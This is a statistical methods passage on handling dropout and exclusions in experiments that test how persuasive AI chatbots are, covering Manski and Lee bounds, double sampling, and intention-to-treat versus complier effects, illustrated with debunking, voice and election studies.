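Researchers can calculate the full range of possible effects without guessing what the missing people thought. For the largest possible effect, they give everyone missing from the persuasion arm the most favourable score on the scale and everyone missing from the control arm the least favourable. For the smallest, they do the reverse. Apart from sampling error, the true average effect for everyone in the experiment must lie between these two results, which are often called Manski bounds after Charles Manski, who popularised them in economics.

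Coppock and colleagues show that the width of the range depends only on the scale and the share missing from each arm:

width = (highest score − lowest score) × (share missing in one arm + share missing in the other)

On a scale from 0 to 100, each percentage point of attrition in either arm therefore adds one point to the width of the worst-case bounds. In the Trump experiment, 10.2 percent of believers were missing from the debunking arm and 2.3 percent from the pets arm, so the bounds are 12.5 points wide.

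Where the range falls depends on the average ratings in the two arms. If those who finished the debunking conversation averaged 60, those who finished the pets debate averaged 69.13, and the bounds on the effect run from −16.0 to −3.5, where negative numbers mean that debunking reduced belief. The range excludes zero as long as those who finished the debunking conversation averaged more than about 17, which is a safe assumption for people selected because they believed in a conspiracy. Even extremely unfavourable assumptions about the missing people would not reverse this result, though the bounds do not yet allow for chance.

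Worst-case bounds are much less useful when many outcomes are missing. *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2008) examined whether Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people, raised hourly wages. Wages exist only for people who have a job, and four years after random assignment, more than 40 percent of participants had no job. The worst-case bounds on the effect ran from −75 percent to +80 percent.

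Bigger experiments do not narrow the gap between the bounds. In simulations by Coppock and colleagues, a sample 100 times as large reduced the error due to chance but left the gap just as wide.

As a compromise, Coppock and colleagues assume that a share δ of the missing people would have the most extreme possible score and that the rest would have answered, on average, like the people whose answers the researchers recorded. Setting δ to 0 gives a single estimate, and setting it to 1 gives the worst-case bounds. Researchers can then report the value of δ at which the effect stops being statistically distinguishable from zero. In the Trump experiment, δ = 0.2 would make the bounds 2.5 points wide.

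*Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (Rubinstein, Agniel and colleagues, 2024) develops bounds for studies in which some outcomes go missing for reasons unrelated to the outcome and others do not, in unknown proportions. Online chats fit that description well, since technical faults cut some people off while others leave because they dislike what they are reading.

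### Lee bounds

Lee's method narrows the range by making one assumption about who leaves and estimating the effect for a smaller group of people. It first sorts people by what they would do in each arm, which gives four possibilities for the debunking conversation and the pets debate.

| Kind of person | If assigned to debunking | If assigned to the pets debate |
|---|---|---|
| Always-responder | Finishes | Finishes |
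| Finishes only the pets debate | Quits | Finishes |
| Finishes only the debunking conversation | Finishes | Quits |
| Never finishes | Quits | Quits |

Lee bounds describe the effect on always-responders, the only people whose opinions researchers would record whichever arm they were in. The bounds assume monotonicity, which means that being in one arm rather than the other can cause some people to stay or some people to drop out, but not both. The pets arm kept more of its participants in the Trump experiment, so under monotonicity nobody belongs in the third row. Everyone who finished the debunking conversation would also have finished the pets debate and is therefore an always-responder.

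The people who finished the pets debate are a mixture. For every 100 people assigned to each arm, 97.7 finished the pets debate and 89.8 finished the debunking conversation. The extra 7.9 people finished only because they were in the pets arm, and they make up 8.1 percent of those who finished there. Researchers can't tell which people they are, but they can see what happens in the two most extreme cases. The calculation has four steps:

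1. Work out the share of participants each arm retained. Call the higher share p(better) and the lower one p(worse).
2. Calculate the share to trim, 1 − p(worse)/p(better). In this case it is 1 − 0.898/0.977, or 8.1 percent.
3. In the better-retained arm, delete that share of people, starting with the highest final scores, and recalculate the difference between the arms.
4. Put those people back, delete the same share starting with the lowest scores, and recalculate the difference again.

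In the Trump experiment, 128 people finished the pets debate, and 8.1 percent of them is about ten people. Deleting the ten with the weakest conspiracy beliefs raises the average in the pets arm and gives an effect of −12.01. Deleting the ten with the strongest beliefs lowers the average and gives −7.49. These two estimates are the bounds on the effect. The untrimmed difference, −9.13, is closer to −7.49 because the weakest believers were further from the average than the strongest.

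These bounds are 4.5 points wide, compared with 12.5 for the worst-case bounds. Lee proved that no narrower range is possible without further assumptions or data. The method also works for outcomes with no natural maximum, such as wages or donations, because it doesn't fill in missing values. In the Job Corps study, it produced bounds of 4.2 to 4.3 percent for the effect on wages 90 weeks after assignment, even though about 54 percent of wages were missing. The bounds were narrow because almost equal shares of the two groups had jobs that week.

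### Bounds after the Trump and Kirk shootings

Lee bounds account for missing participants but not for chance variation in who was sampled. To measure how much each end of the range varied, Costello and colleagues repeated the calculation on 2,000 random resamples of their participants (bootstrapping). They then extended both ends by 1.96 standard errors to get an outer 95 percent interval. The table gives the results for the belief that participants described in their own words. The last column is calculated from the retention rates.

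| Comparison with debunking | Retention: debunking / comparison | Share trimmed | Difference before trimming | Lee bounds | Outer 95% interval | Width of worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump, pets debate | 89.8% / 97.7% | 8.1% | −9.13 | −12.01 to −7.49 | −16.61 to −2.84 | 12.5 |
| Trump, fact list | 89.8% / 100% | 10.2% | −4.58 | −8.96 to −1.80 | −13.90 to 3.50 | 10.2 |
| Kirk, pets debate | 97.2% / 96.5% | 0.7% | −7.95 | −8.18 to −7.40 | −11.65 to −3.77 | 6.3 |
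| Kirk, fact list | 97.2% / 99.6% | 2.4% | −6.15 | −7.55 to −5.58 | −10.92 to −2.25 | 3.2 |

The comparison with the pets debate holds up in both experiments, because even the outer intervals exclude zero. The comparison with the fact list is weaker after the Trump shooting. The main analysis found a statistically significant reduction of 5.60 points (p = 0.004), but the outer interval runs from a reduction of 13.90 points to an increase of 3.50.

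Missing people alone could hardly have produced the untrimmed difference of 4.58 points. To bring it down to zero, the 24 missing believers would have had to average 45 points higher than the people who finished the debunking conversation. If those who finished averaged 60, the missing people would have had to average 105, which is above the top of the scale. But a modest effect, a 10 percent loss and a comparison arm of only 96 people together leave too much room for error.

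The outer interval is also wider than necessary because it covers the whole range between the bounds, and the true effect is a single number in that range. Coppock and colleagues describe a narrower interval that has a 95 percent probability of covering the true effect. When the bounds are far apart, this interval extends beyond each bound by about 1.64 standard errors instead of 1.96. For the fact list in the Trump experiment, the upper end would fall from 3.50 to about 2.6, which is still above zero.

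The Kirk experiment lost 2.2 percent of its participants, compared with 4.6 percent in the Trump experiment. Across all participants, 28 quit the debunking conversation, 12 quit the pets debate and 3 quit the fact list. The debunking arm was twice the size of each of the others, and its dropout rate among believers was slightly lower than the pets arm's. The trims are small. The two experiments also measured belief in a cover-up, belief in hidden factors and trust in the official explanation. All seven comparisons that were significant in the Kirk experiment's main analysis have outer intervals that exclude zero. The same is true of three of the five in the Trump experiment, though one excludes zero only narrowly, with an upper limit of −0.03.

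The main analysis found a 6.95-point reduction, which is outside the Lee bounds of 7.49 to 12.01, but the two results are compatible. The main analysis adjusted for earlier belief and averaged over everyone assigned, counting people who left as unchanged. The bounds use unadjusted final ratings and apply only to always-responders.

### When different tasks repel different people

Monotonicity is hard to believe when both arms require effort, because each arm may drive away people who would have finished the other. Some people would quit an argument about an assassination attempt but finish a conversation about pets. Others, who signed up for a study about current events, would do the reverse. Three believers quit the pets debate in the Trump experiment, and nobody knows whether they would have finished the debunking conversation.

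In the experiment after the Trump shooting, monotonicity meant assuming that nobody would finish the debunking conversation but quit the pets debate. The experiment after the Kirk shooting used almost the same tasks but required the opposite assumption, that nobody would finish the pets debate but quit the debunking conversation, because the debunking arm kept slightly more of its believers. That arm was missing 15 of 530 believers (2.8%) and the pets arm 9 of 257 (3.5%), so the direction of the assumption depended on which of two similar rates happened to be lower.

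Lee bounds can therefore be very narrow even when many people drop out of an experiment. In the second study by Hopkins and colleagues, 14.1 percent of people quit the evidence-based conversation about election fraud and 14.9 percent quit the argument about pets. These rates are so close that the method would trim only 0.9 percent of one arm. Worst-case bounds on the same data would be 29 points wide, compared with an estimated effect of 3.6 points. If different kinds of people quit the two conversations, the narrow bounds would be misleading.

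Lee also describes a method by the statisticians Junni Zhang and Donald Rubin that doesn't assume monotonicity. The people who would quit debunking but finish the pets debate can't outnumber all the people who would quit debunking. In the Trump experiment, they therefore make up at most 10.2 percent of participants, or 10.5 percent of those who finished the pets debate. By the same reasoning, at most 2.6 percent of those who finished the debunking conversation would have quit the pets debate. Trimming both arms by these shares, from opposite ends, gives the bounds. The method gives a useful answer only if the retention rates of the two arms add up to more than 100 percent, which is true of every study discussed so far.

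Costello and colleagues did not report these wider bounds, but their published figures and the 0-to-100 rating scale limit how wide the bounds could be. Before allowing for chance, debunking would have reduced the average belief of always-responders by at least 5 points relative to the pets debate in the Trump experiment, and by at least 4.5 points in the Kirk experiment. So the conclusion that debunking reduced belief more than the pets debate does not depend on monotonicity, although the very narrow Kirk bounds do. In the study by Hopkins and colleagues, the method would trim about 17 percent of each arm, and the bounds on the 3.6-point effect would almost certainly include zero.

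Monotonicity is easier to accept when the arms differ only by an extra task. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested whether a briefing on common persuasion tactics helped Americans tell true news claims from false ones written by AI. Everyone rated 20 claims, but some first read the briefing and practised on three examples. A long briefing might make people leave, but it is unlikely to keep someone who would have quit without it. In the full-briefing arm, 145 of 169 people finished, compared with 155 of 169 in the arm without a briefing.

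In the untrimmed data, the briefing widened the gap between participants' ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points on a seven-point scale. The Lee bounds on this effect were 0.05 and 0.43. Both are above zero, but the result was not statistically significant, because the 95 percent interval that also allows for chance ran from −0.28 to 0.76. Guo and colleagues therefore concluded only that attrition by itself could not reverse the direction of the result.

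Researchers can't test monotonicity directly, because nobody takes part in both arms. Lee suggests a partial check for experiments where both arms retain the same share of people. If monotonicity holds, everyone who finished either arm is an always-responder, so the finishers in the two arms should have similar ages, politics and prior opinions. A clear difference would count against the assumption, but finding none proves little, because people who quit out of boredom and people who quit in anger may have given similar answers to the initial survey.

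### Following up a random sample of leavers

The methods so far use data that researchers already have, but Coppock and colleagues propose collecting more. In double sampling, researchers choose a random sample of the people whose outcomes are missing and make a serious effort to reach them, for example by offering more money or contacting them in another way. Because the sample is random, its answers can represent all the missing people. The British experiments of 2025 were missing 2,502 final opinions, so a team could spend its money on reaching a random 250 of those people instead of sending everyone a reminder that most would ignore.

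If everyone in the follow-up sample answers, researchers can estimate the average effect without assuming that people who left resemble people who stayed. If some still don't answer, the researchers calculate worst-case bounds for those people only. Each arm then contributes this much to the width:

(highest score − lowest score) × share missing at first × share of the follow-up sample still missing

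If Costello and colleagues had reached 80 percent of the believers who left the Trump experiment, the worst-case bounds on the effect relative to the pets debate would have been 2.5 points wide instead of 12.5. Only 27 believers were missing, so they could have tried to contact all of them rather than a sample.

Coppock and colleagues tried the method on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants read a news article that described American voters either as bitterly divided or as looking for common ground, then answered questions about policy. Outcomes were missing for 536 of the 1,980 participants. Following up 100 of them reduced the width of the bounds from 3.25 points to 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 6.

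The method assumes that people give the same answer in the follow-up as they would have given in the original survey. Coppock and colleagues call this outcome stability and list ways it can fail. A different form of interview or a larger payment may change people's answers, and the effect of the treatment may fade before the researchers contact them.

Fading is a particular concern for persuasive conversations, because someone who quits on Monday and answers on Friday may have forgotten most of what the chatbot said. If so, the follow-up will miss an effect that the original survey would have detected. Researchers can reduce the problem by contacting dropouts within hours and asking exactly the same questions on the same kind of page. They should not pursue people who left because they no longer wanted to take part, so some outcomes will stay missing regardless of budget.

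### Using what people said beforehand

Researchers can also narrow the bounds by trimming within groups of similar people. Ordinary Lee bounds allow for the possibility that the extra people in the better-retained arm had the most extreme final opinions in the whole arm. If 8 percent of the strong believers and 8 percent of the doubters in that arm are extra, researchers can instead trim 8 percent of each group and average the results. Final opinions vary less within a group than across the whole arm, so removing the most extreme people changes the averages less.

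Samii's *Generalizing trimming bounds for endogenously missing outcome data using random forests* extends this approach to large numbers of background characteristics. It uses a random forest, a prediction method that combines many decision trees, to find which characteristics matter. Most persuasion studies ask for the same opinion before and after the conversation, and the earlier rating is an especially useful characteristic to include. The published bounds for the Trump and Kirk experiments do not use participants' earlier ratings, so they could probably be narrower.

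Dividing people into groups also allows a more believable form of monotonicity. Ferman, Siqueira and Possebom (2026), in *Partial Identification under Stratified Randomization*, note that Vira Semenova has generalised Lee's assumption so that its direction can depend on people's characteristics. A debunking conversation could then drive away only people who distrust AI, while a debate about pets could drive away only people with a strong interest in politics. Two people with the same recorded characteristics still could not react in opposite ways under this assumption.

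Ferman and colleagues study experiments that randomise within blocks, for example by assigning exactly half of each small group of similar participants to the persuasion arm. They found that the usual standard errors for Lee bounds are too large in such experiments, because blocking makes the arms more alike than randomising each participant independently would. If the share assigned to persuasion varies across blocks, the ordinary bounds are wrong and researchers need a weighted version.

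Conformal inference predicts the treatment's effect on each missing person. *Conformal Inference for Experimental Attrition in Social Science Research* trains a prediction model on some of the people who stayed and measures its errors on others. It then puts a margin around each prediction wide enough to have covered, say, 95 percent of those errors, giving more weight to people who resemble those who left. The method has two stages because the effect is the difference between two potential outcomes, and researchers see only one of them even for a person who stayed.

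The margins work even with a poor prediction model, because the model's larger errors make them wider. But like weighting, they require that the data be missing at random and that some people similar to those who left have stayed. If people left because the conversation itself annoyed them, the margins can be in the wrong place. Lee bounds and worst-case bounds avoid this problem because they don't limit how different the people who left might be.

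Weighting, prediction and trimming within groups all require information about the people who left. Guo and colleagues wanted to use demographics to narrow their Lee bounds, but 86 of the 91 people who dropped out after assignment had returned the study on Prolific (given up their place), and Prolific hides the demographics of people who do this. The survey itself asked for demographics at the end, after most of these people had left. Costello, Rabb and their team asked about demographics, trust in AI and earlier beliefs before assigning anyone to an arm, so they could compare the people who left with those who stayed. The two groups were similar in most respects, although those who quit the Trump experiment reported slightly more trust in AI.

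## Intention-to-treat and per-protocol analysis

Some participants give up on a conversation but still answer the final questions. The same data can give very different results depending on how researchers treat these people in the analysis.

### Three estimates from one experiment

The intention-to-treat (ITT) effect is the effect of being assigned to an arm. Researchers calculate it by comparing everyone assigned to the persuasion arm with everyone assigned to the control arm, regardless of what they did afterwards. A per-protocol analysis keeps only people who followed the study's instructions, for example by finishing the conversation. The complier average causal effect (CACE) is the average effect on people who would have the conversation if assigned to it but not otherwise.

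Suppose 60 percent of people would finish a persuasive conversation and move 10 points towards the model's position, while the other 40 percent would quit early and not move. The finishers also favour that position more at the start, and everyone answers the final questions.

| Kind of person | Share | Final opinion if in control arm | Final opinion if in persuasion arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would finish the persuasive conversation | 60% | 55 | 65 |
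| Would quit it | 40% | 45 | 45 |
| Everyone | 100% | 51 | 57 |

The ITT effect is 57 − 51, or 6 points. The CACE is 10 points, the amount the conversation moves the people who have it. Comparing the finishers with the whole control arm gives 65 − 51, or 14 points, which is more than the conversation moves anyone. The extra 4 points arise because the finishers would have scored 55 without the conversation, while the control arm averages 51.

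The comparison is still biased if the analysis drops non-finishers from both arms. If the control chat is about dogs, perhaps 90 percent of people would finish it, including most of those who would have quit the persuasive chat. The control finishers would then average 51.7, and the estimated effect would be 13.3 points.

### From the ITT effect to the CACE

Researchers can't see which members of the control arm would have finished the persuasive conversation, so they can't compare the finishers with their exact counterparts. They can still work out the CACE from the ITT effect. To do so, they divide people into four types:

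- Compliers have the conversation if assigned to it and not otherwise.
- Never-takers do not have it in either arm.
- Always-takers have it in either arm, for example by finding the chatbot themselves.
- Defiers have it only if assigned to the control arm.

Random assignment gives both arms the same mix of types, on average. The ITT effect is therefore the effect of assignment on each type, weighted by that type's share of participants. Two assumptions simplify this sum. One is the exclusion restriction, which means that assignment changes opinions only by changing who has the conversation. Never-takers and always-takers do the same thing in either arm, so assignment has no effect on them. The other assumption is monotonicity, which here means that there are no defiers. That leaves only the compliers:

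ITT effect = share of compliers × CACE

The people treated in the persuasion arm are compliers and always-takers, while those treated in the control arm are always-takers alone. Subtracting one share from the other gives the share of compliers, so:

CACE = ITT effect ÷ (share treated in the persuasion arm − share treated in the control arm)

In the example, this is 6 ÷ (0.60 − 0), or 10 points. The division increases the margin of error by about the same factor as the effect, so the result is no more certain. An ITT effect of 6 points, give or take 3, becomes a CACE of 10 points, give or take 5.

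Monotonicity is easy to accept in most chatbot experiments, because the software gives the control arm no access to the persuasive model. (Lee bounds rely on a different monotonicity assumption, about who gives a final opinion.) The exclusion restriction is harder to satisfy, and whether it holds depends on how the study defines having the conversation. If only people who finish the conversation count as treated, someone who read three messages and quit is "untreated", even though those messages may have changed their mind.

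Suppose the people who quit in the example had moved 3 points instead of none. The ITT effect would be 7.2 points, and dividing by 0.60 would give 12, which is too high because dividing this way attributes the quitters' movement to the finishers. Researchers can avoid this error by counting everyone who saw at least one persuasive message as treated. If 95 percent of people did, the average effect among them (the CACE) would be 7.6 points.

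Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, warn against a similar mistake with manipulation checks, which are questions that test whether people took in the treatment. The mistake is to count everyone who failed the check as untreated and divide the intention-to-treat effect by the difference in pass rates. This breaks the exclusion restriction, because people who can't answer a question about a text may still have been influenced by it.

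### Unfinished conversations and missing opinions

ITT analysis includes people who did not finish the conversation, but it needs a final opinion from everyone. If the 40 percent who quit the conversation also closed the survey, the persuasion arm's recorded average would be 65, against 51 in the control arm, and the estimated effect would again be 14 points. That comparison would not be an intention-to-treat analysis, even if a paper called it one. Carry-forward imputation would bring the estimate back to 6 points here, because the people who quit had not changed their opinions.

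Researchers can prevent much of this loss by letting people end the conversation early, answer the final questions and still receive full payment. Chen and colleagues let participants move on early and lost very few final opinions. If people must complete five rounds before they see the final questions, anyone who loses patience and quits sooner will have no recorded outcome.

### What an earlier opinion repairs

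As with attrition, measuring the same opinion before the conversation removes only part of the bias. In the example, the finishers go from 55 to 65 while the control arm stays at 51, so comparing changes gives an effect of 10 points, rather than the 14 from comparing final opinions. The 10 points are the effect on finishers, which is still larger than the 6-point effect of assigning people to the conversation.

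Comparing changes also assumes that, without the persuasion, the finishers would have moved by the same average amount as the control arm. Suppose the finishers are more open-minded and would move 3 points towards the policy after any chat, just from thinking about it again, while the others would not move. The finishers in the persuasion arm would then move 13 points and the control arm 1.8 on average, giving an estimate of 11.2 when the true effect on finishers is 10.

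*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models that argued for candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. In the published *Peer Review File*, one referee asked at what point people dropped out, because those willing to continue "may also be more amenable to LLMs". An exploratory analysis of the Canadian experiment gives this concern some support. Trust in AI was the most important predictor of how far people moved, and effects were larger among those who trusted it more.

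Asking about people's opinions or traits before a treatment can change how they react to it. Someone who has just rated a policy 20 out of 100, for example, may be reluctant to rate it 60 ten minutes later. But if researchers measure a trait after the treatment, the treatment may have changed it. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) analyses this trade-off.

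### Why dropping participants undoes randomisation

Random assignment balances the people who enter each arm. If researchers keep only the people who pass some test, and the treatment affects who passes, the remaining groups no longer match. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) demonstrated this with an experiment on 1,234 people in April 2017.

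Participants read a short biography of Allison Eid, a justice on the Colorado Supreme Court. Some of them, chosen at random, also read that Donald Trump had named her as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. Most participants were Democrats, and the sentence about Trump lowered their willingness to keep her in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale.

The researchers then split participants by how close they felt to Eid ideologically, using a question asked after the biography. The sentence about Trump appeared to raise support by 0.26 points among participants who felt close to her and to lower it by 0.46 points among the rest. Both estimates were statistically significant but biased.

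The sentence had made Eid seem more conservative, so people who felt close to her after reading it were more conservative than people who felt close to her without reading it, by about one point on a seven-point scale. The "close" groups in the two arms were therefore not comparable, although the original arms had been.

Deleting participants for what they did during a conversation has the same effect. Aronow and colleagues point out that it amounts to creating differential attrition on purpose. It is also common. Montgomery and colleagues reviewed 75 articles with experiments, published in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014. In about a quarter of them, the researchers dropped or selected cases based on a variable the treatment could have affected. The share was 47 percent when the count included articles that controlled for such a variable in a regression.

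As with attrition, exclusions can bias a result even when their rates are equal in the two arms. Aronow and colleagues prove this with a hypothetical treatment that has no effect. A third of people support a policy and would fail the attention check only in the first arm. A third oppose it and would fail only in the second arm. The remaining third oppose it and would pass in either. Each arm loses a third of its people, but everyone left in the first arm opposes the policy while half of those left in the second support it, so the exclusions alone create a difference of 50 percentage points.

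Their real data show a similar mismatch. They repeated a survey experiment in which Americans read about a plan to destroy an Al Qaeda nuclear laboratory. Every version of the text gave nuclear weapons a 90 percent chance of success, but the chance for conventional weapons was 90, 70 or 45 percent. Similar shares of people failed the manipulation check in the 90 and 45 percent versions (6.4 and 7.5 percent), but women made up 25 percent of those who failed in one version and 64 percent in the other.

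The original researchers dropped people who failed the check and found that support for a nuclear strike rose steadily as conventional weapons became less effective. When Aronow and colleagues kept everyone, support was practically the same in the 70 percent and 45 percent versions. Many of the people who failed had mistaken a moderate gap between the weapons for a large one. This misreading was part of how the text affected opinion, and dropping those people hid that effect.

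### Exclusion rules in chatbot studies

Unlike earlier survey researchers, those who run chatbot experiments can read the whole conversation, which gives them another reason to exclude people. A transcript of one-word replies looks like bad data, but the treatment helped to produce it.

Some per-protocol analyses include only participants who completed a minimum number of turns. If the minimum is five, participants in the persuasion arm have to tolerate five rounds of disagreement, while those in the control arm only have to keep discussing an unrelated topic, such as dogs. The rule therefore tends to exclude stubborn people from the persuasion arm and bored people from the control arm. Short chats are also hard to interpret, because a person may stop after two turns out of irritation or because the second message convinced them.

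Deleting off-topic chats is risky for a similar reason. Someone who answers an argument about immigration by asking for a recipe may not be taking the study seriously, or may be changing the subject to avoid the argument. Removing people who resist in this way makes the model look more persuasive. In a control chat about everyday life, the same request might count as on topic, and the person would be kept in the analysis.

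In a late attention check, researchers can ask people what the chatbot argued or tell them to tick a certain box. Both kinds are easier to fail after a tiring conversation. When asked what the chatbot argued, people may also answer according to what they already believe.

Using a language model to grade participants' engagement makes the rule consistent and saves labour, but the grades still depend on what happened after assignment, however accurate they are. The writing test in the British experiments of 2025 avoided this problem because it came before assignment.

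The same caution applies to claims that people who talked for longer changed their views more. People choose how long to talk, partly in response to how the conversation is going, so those who talked longer may already have been more open to the argument.

Researchers who want to know about engaged participants have better options. They can put the test before assignment, or use answers from before assignment to predict who will engage and estimate the ITT effect among people predicted to do so. If they must exclude people after assignment, they can report how many they excluded from each arm and why, along with the result with everyone included. They can also apply the trimming bounds used for missing outcomes. These bounds may be narrow when few people are excluded, but in the nuclear weapons experiment they were too wide to be very useful.

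### A voice experiment that lost 29 percent of its participants

In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) account for participants lost to attrition and exclusion. British participants from Prolific rated feminism on a scale from 0 (it has not gone far enough) to 10 (it has gone too far). People in three of the four arms then talked aloud with OpenAI's GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes. The model was told to hold that feminism had not gone far enough in one arm, to hold that it had gone too far in another, and to discuss the question in the third. Participants in the control arm recorded a short statement of their own views.

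Compared with the control arm, the "not far enough" model moved people 0.96 points towards its position, and the "too far" model moved them 0.38 points towards its own. The model with no assigned stance moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

| Stage | Lost | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the study on Prolific | | 1,082 |
| Never entered the survey, or did not reach or pass the first attention check | 212 | 870 |
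| Quit before giving a final opinion | 168 | 702 |
| Quit after giving a final opinion | 18 | 684 |
| Returned their submission on Prolific | 41 | 643 |
| The model received no reply from them | 14 | 629 |
| Failed a second attention check | 9 | 620 |
| Transcript missing | 2 | 618 |
| Ran out of time on Prolific | 1 | 617 |
| Very short, incoherent conversation | 1 | 616 |

Of the 870 people who passed the first check, 186 did not complete the study and the researchers excluded another 68. This loss of 29.2 percent is about nine times the share lost in the British text experiments of 2025. The counts imply that 86 of these 254 had given a final opinion. Including them would raise the share of participants analyzed from 71 to 81 percent and bring the analysis closer to intention-to-treat, although the researchers may not be allowed to use answers from people who withdrew.

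Frantzi and colleagues argue that the attrition was "most likely related to technical difficulties and largely random". In their logs, 107 of the 254 people never opened the web application that ran the conversations, and another 92 opened it but had no conversation. The other 55 talked with the model for an average of 3.2 minutes.

The logs show that most of the people who dropped out never heard the model, so its arguments can't have made them leave. Their loss is also unlikely to bias comparisons between the three AI arms. The model began every conversation with the same greeting, so people who left before the greeting presumably had the same experience whatever stance the model was going to take.

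The comparison with the control arm is less reliable. Someone who never opened the application may have had a broken microphone, or may have decided not to discuss feminism aloud with a machine. People who disliked that idea could leave the AI arms, while similar people in the control arm only had to record their own views. Even technical faults may not be random if they mostly affect people with old computers, who may also be older and hold different opinions.

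The researchers later removed 29 people who had no working conversation. For 14 of them, the model failed to connect. For the other 15, the call ended after a long silence or because the participant hung up. Either could have been due to a technical fault or the participant's choice.

The technical explanation is weakest for the 55 people who talked but are missing from the final analysis. The conversations that were analyzed averaged 10.4 minutes, so these people may have left partway through an argument they disliked. The researchers also asked ten people to return their submissions because of "insufficient engagement". Four had audio problems, four had said only a sentence or two, and two had incoherent conversations. Ten people can't change the result much, but nobody in the control arm could be removed for this reason.

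A test for differences in attrition between the four arms gave p = .064, which the researchers took as no evidence of differential attrition. The test statistic implies that the arms' loss rates typically differed from the overall rate by about 4 percentage points, which is not negligible. The final analysis had 164 people in the control arm, 164 in the arm with no assigned stance, 151 in "not far enough" and 137 in "too far". The arms probably started with somewhat different numbers, because equal starting numbers would have meant losses of 25 to 37 percent and a p-value of about .01.

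Among the people analysed, opinions before the conversation did not differ significantly between arms (p = .67). In the control arm, earlier and final opinions were closely correlated (r = .94), so adjusting for the earlier opinion should remove most of the bias from differences in starting views, but not the bias from differences in how easily people change their minds. If none of the 254 missing people would have changed their opinions, and each arm lost the same share of its participants, the effect of the "not far enough" model would fall from 0.96 to 0.68 points and that of the "too far" model from 0.38 to 0.27.

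Those are still noticeable effects, and there is no sign in the logs that the missing people would have moved in the opposite direction, but the data alone cannot rule it out. With 29 percent missing from each arm, worst-case bounds on a 10-point scale would be 5.8 points wide and include zero for all three models. Technical trouble plausibly explains much of the loss, but the evidence does not show that the loss was random.

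### An exclusion check in an election experiment

Lin and colleagues had far fewer people to exclude. In their experiment on the 2024 US presidential election, one arm talked with a model arguing for Kamala Harris and the other with one arguing for Donald Trump. The main analysis covered 2,306 people, and the two arms ended 2.88 points apart on a 100-point scale of candidate preference. When they repeated the analysis without 65 people who had failed an attention check, the difference rose to 2.98 points.

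They repeated the analysis for four other outcomes, covering how likely people were to vote and whom they would vote for. Two estimates rose and two fell, all by less than 0.1 points. Only 2.8 percent of the sample had failed the check, which limited the possible bias.

The two estimates of candidate preference imply that the effect among the 65 excluded people was close to zero, although the group is too small for a reliable estimate. Plausibly, people who were not paying attention were not persuaded. If so, excluding them raises the estimate even if it causes no bias, because the new estimate describes a more attentive group.

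### Which effect to report

A campaign that pays to put a chatbot in front of voters needs the ITT effect, because it also pays for the people who close the window. It can't simply use the ITT effect from a paid experiment, where participants have a financial reason to continue. If the CACE is 10 points and only 2 percent of voters would have the conversation, the average shift among everyone the campaign approaches is 0.2 points, provided that those 2 percent are as persuadable as the paid participants who finished.

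To predict how a chatbot will change public opinion, a regulator needs the intention-to-treat (ITT) effect at a realistic rate of use. To decide whether a model is dangerously persuasive, it also needs the complier average causal effect (CACE), because participants' boredom alone can make an ITT effect small. If the regulator relied only on the ITT effect, a company could make its model look safer by testing it in a tedious survey that most people abandon.

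Psychologists who study how arguments change minds will usually want the complier average causal effect (CACE), since people who never read an argument reveal little about how it works. But the CACE formula doesn't help when a study compares two kinds of persuasive conversation, because both arms receive a treatment and each may lose different people. The natural target is then the effect on people who would finish whichever conversation they were assigned, and researchers can usually only put bounds on that effect.

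A per-protocol comparison is reliable if almost everyone finishes, or if people stop for reasons unrelated to their opinions. Otherwise, it can serve as a secondary analysis, adjusted for earlier opinion and reported alongside the ITT effect. If the two estimates differ by more than the completion rate would explain, the people who finished probably differed from the others before the conversation began.

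## Losses between the conversation and the follow-up survey

Many people ignore an invitation to a follow-up survey. Researchers know more about these people than about those who quit halfway through the conversation, because the people who ignore the invitation did give their opinion after the conversation that day. But researchers don't know whether that opinion had changed by the time of the follow-up.

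### How selective return exaggerates durability

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a persuasion arm consists of two halves with the same average starting opinion. People in one half move 20 points towards the model's position and the others don't move, so the immediate effect is 10 points. A month later, the people who moved have kept half of their change, so the true effect at that point is 5 points.

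If a conversation with an AI moves half of the treatment arm by 10 points and the other half not at all, the true average effect is 5 points. If 80 percent of the people who moved answer the follow-up survey, but only 40 percent of the others do, the estimated effect is 6.7 points, which is a third too high. The treatment arm's overall return rate is 60 percent, so if a random 60 percent of the control arm also answers, the return rates are identical despite the bias. The estimate can also be too low, for example if people who changed their minds are embarrassed and skip the survey.

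In this example, researchers can still work out what share of the effect lasted if they measure both effects in the same people. Among those who returned, the effect was 13.3 points immediately and 6.7 points later, so half of it lasted. Comparing the later 6.7 points with the immediate 10 points in the full sample would wrongly suggest that two thirds lasted.

This solution fails if people return because their new opinion lasted. Suppose everyone moves 10 points, and a month later half have kept the new opinion and half have reverted. If 80 percent of those who kept it return for the follow-up, but only 40 percent of those who reverted do, the later effect again looks like 6.7 points instead of 5. The immediate effect among those who returned is 10 points, the same as for everyone else, so nothing recorded on the day would reveal the problem. This could happen if people who kept thinking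 about the topic were both more likely to keep their new opinion and more willing to take another survey.

### The later surveys of the Trump and Kirk experiments

Two months after the rally shooting, a gunman hid on Trump's property and was later charged with attempted assassination. Four days after this second incident, Costello and colleagues began a survey about it, open to everyone from their Trump experiment. They followed up the Kirk experiment after a deadly attack on a Latter-day Saints church in Michigan, about a month after the original conversations. Both surveys tested whether debunking one conspiracy theory had made people more doubtful about others, but didn't ask about the original theory again, so finding no effect could mean either that the original change had faded or that it had never spread to other theories.

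In the Trump experiment, 58.7 percent of believers in the debunking arm returned for the follow-up survey, compared with 58.1 percent in the two comparison arms combined. The odds of believing that only a few powerful people would ever know the truth about the second incident were about half as high in the debunking arm as in the comparison arms (odds ratio 0.52, p = .009). The odds ratio for believing that the truth would stay hidden from most people was similar, at 0.48.

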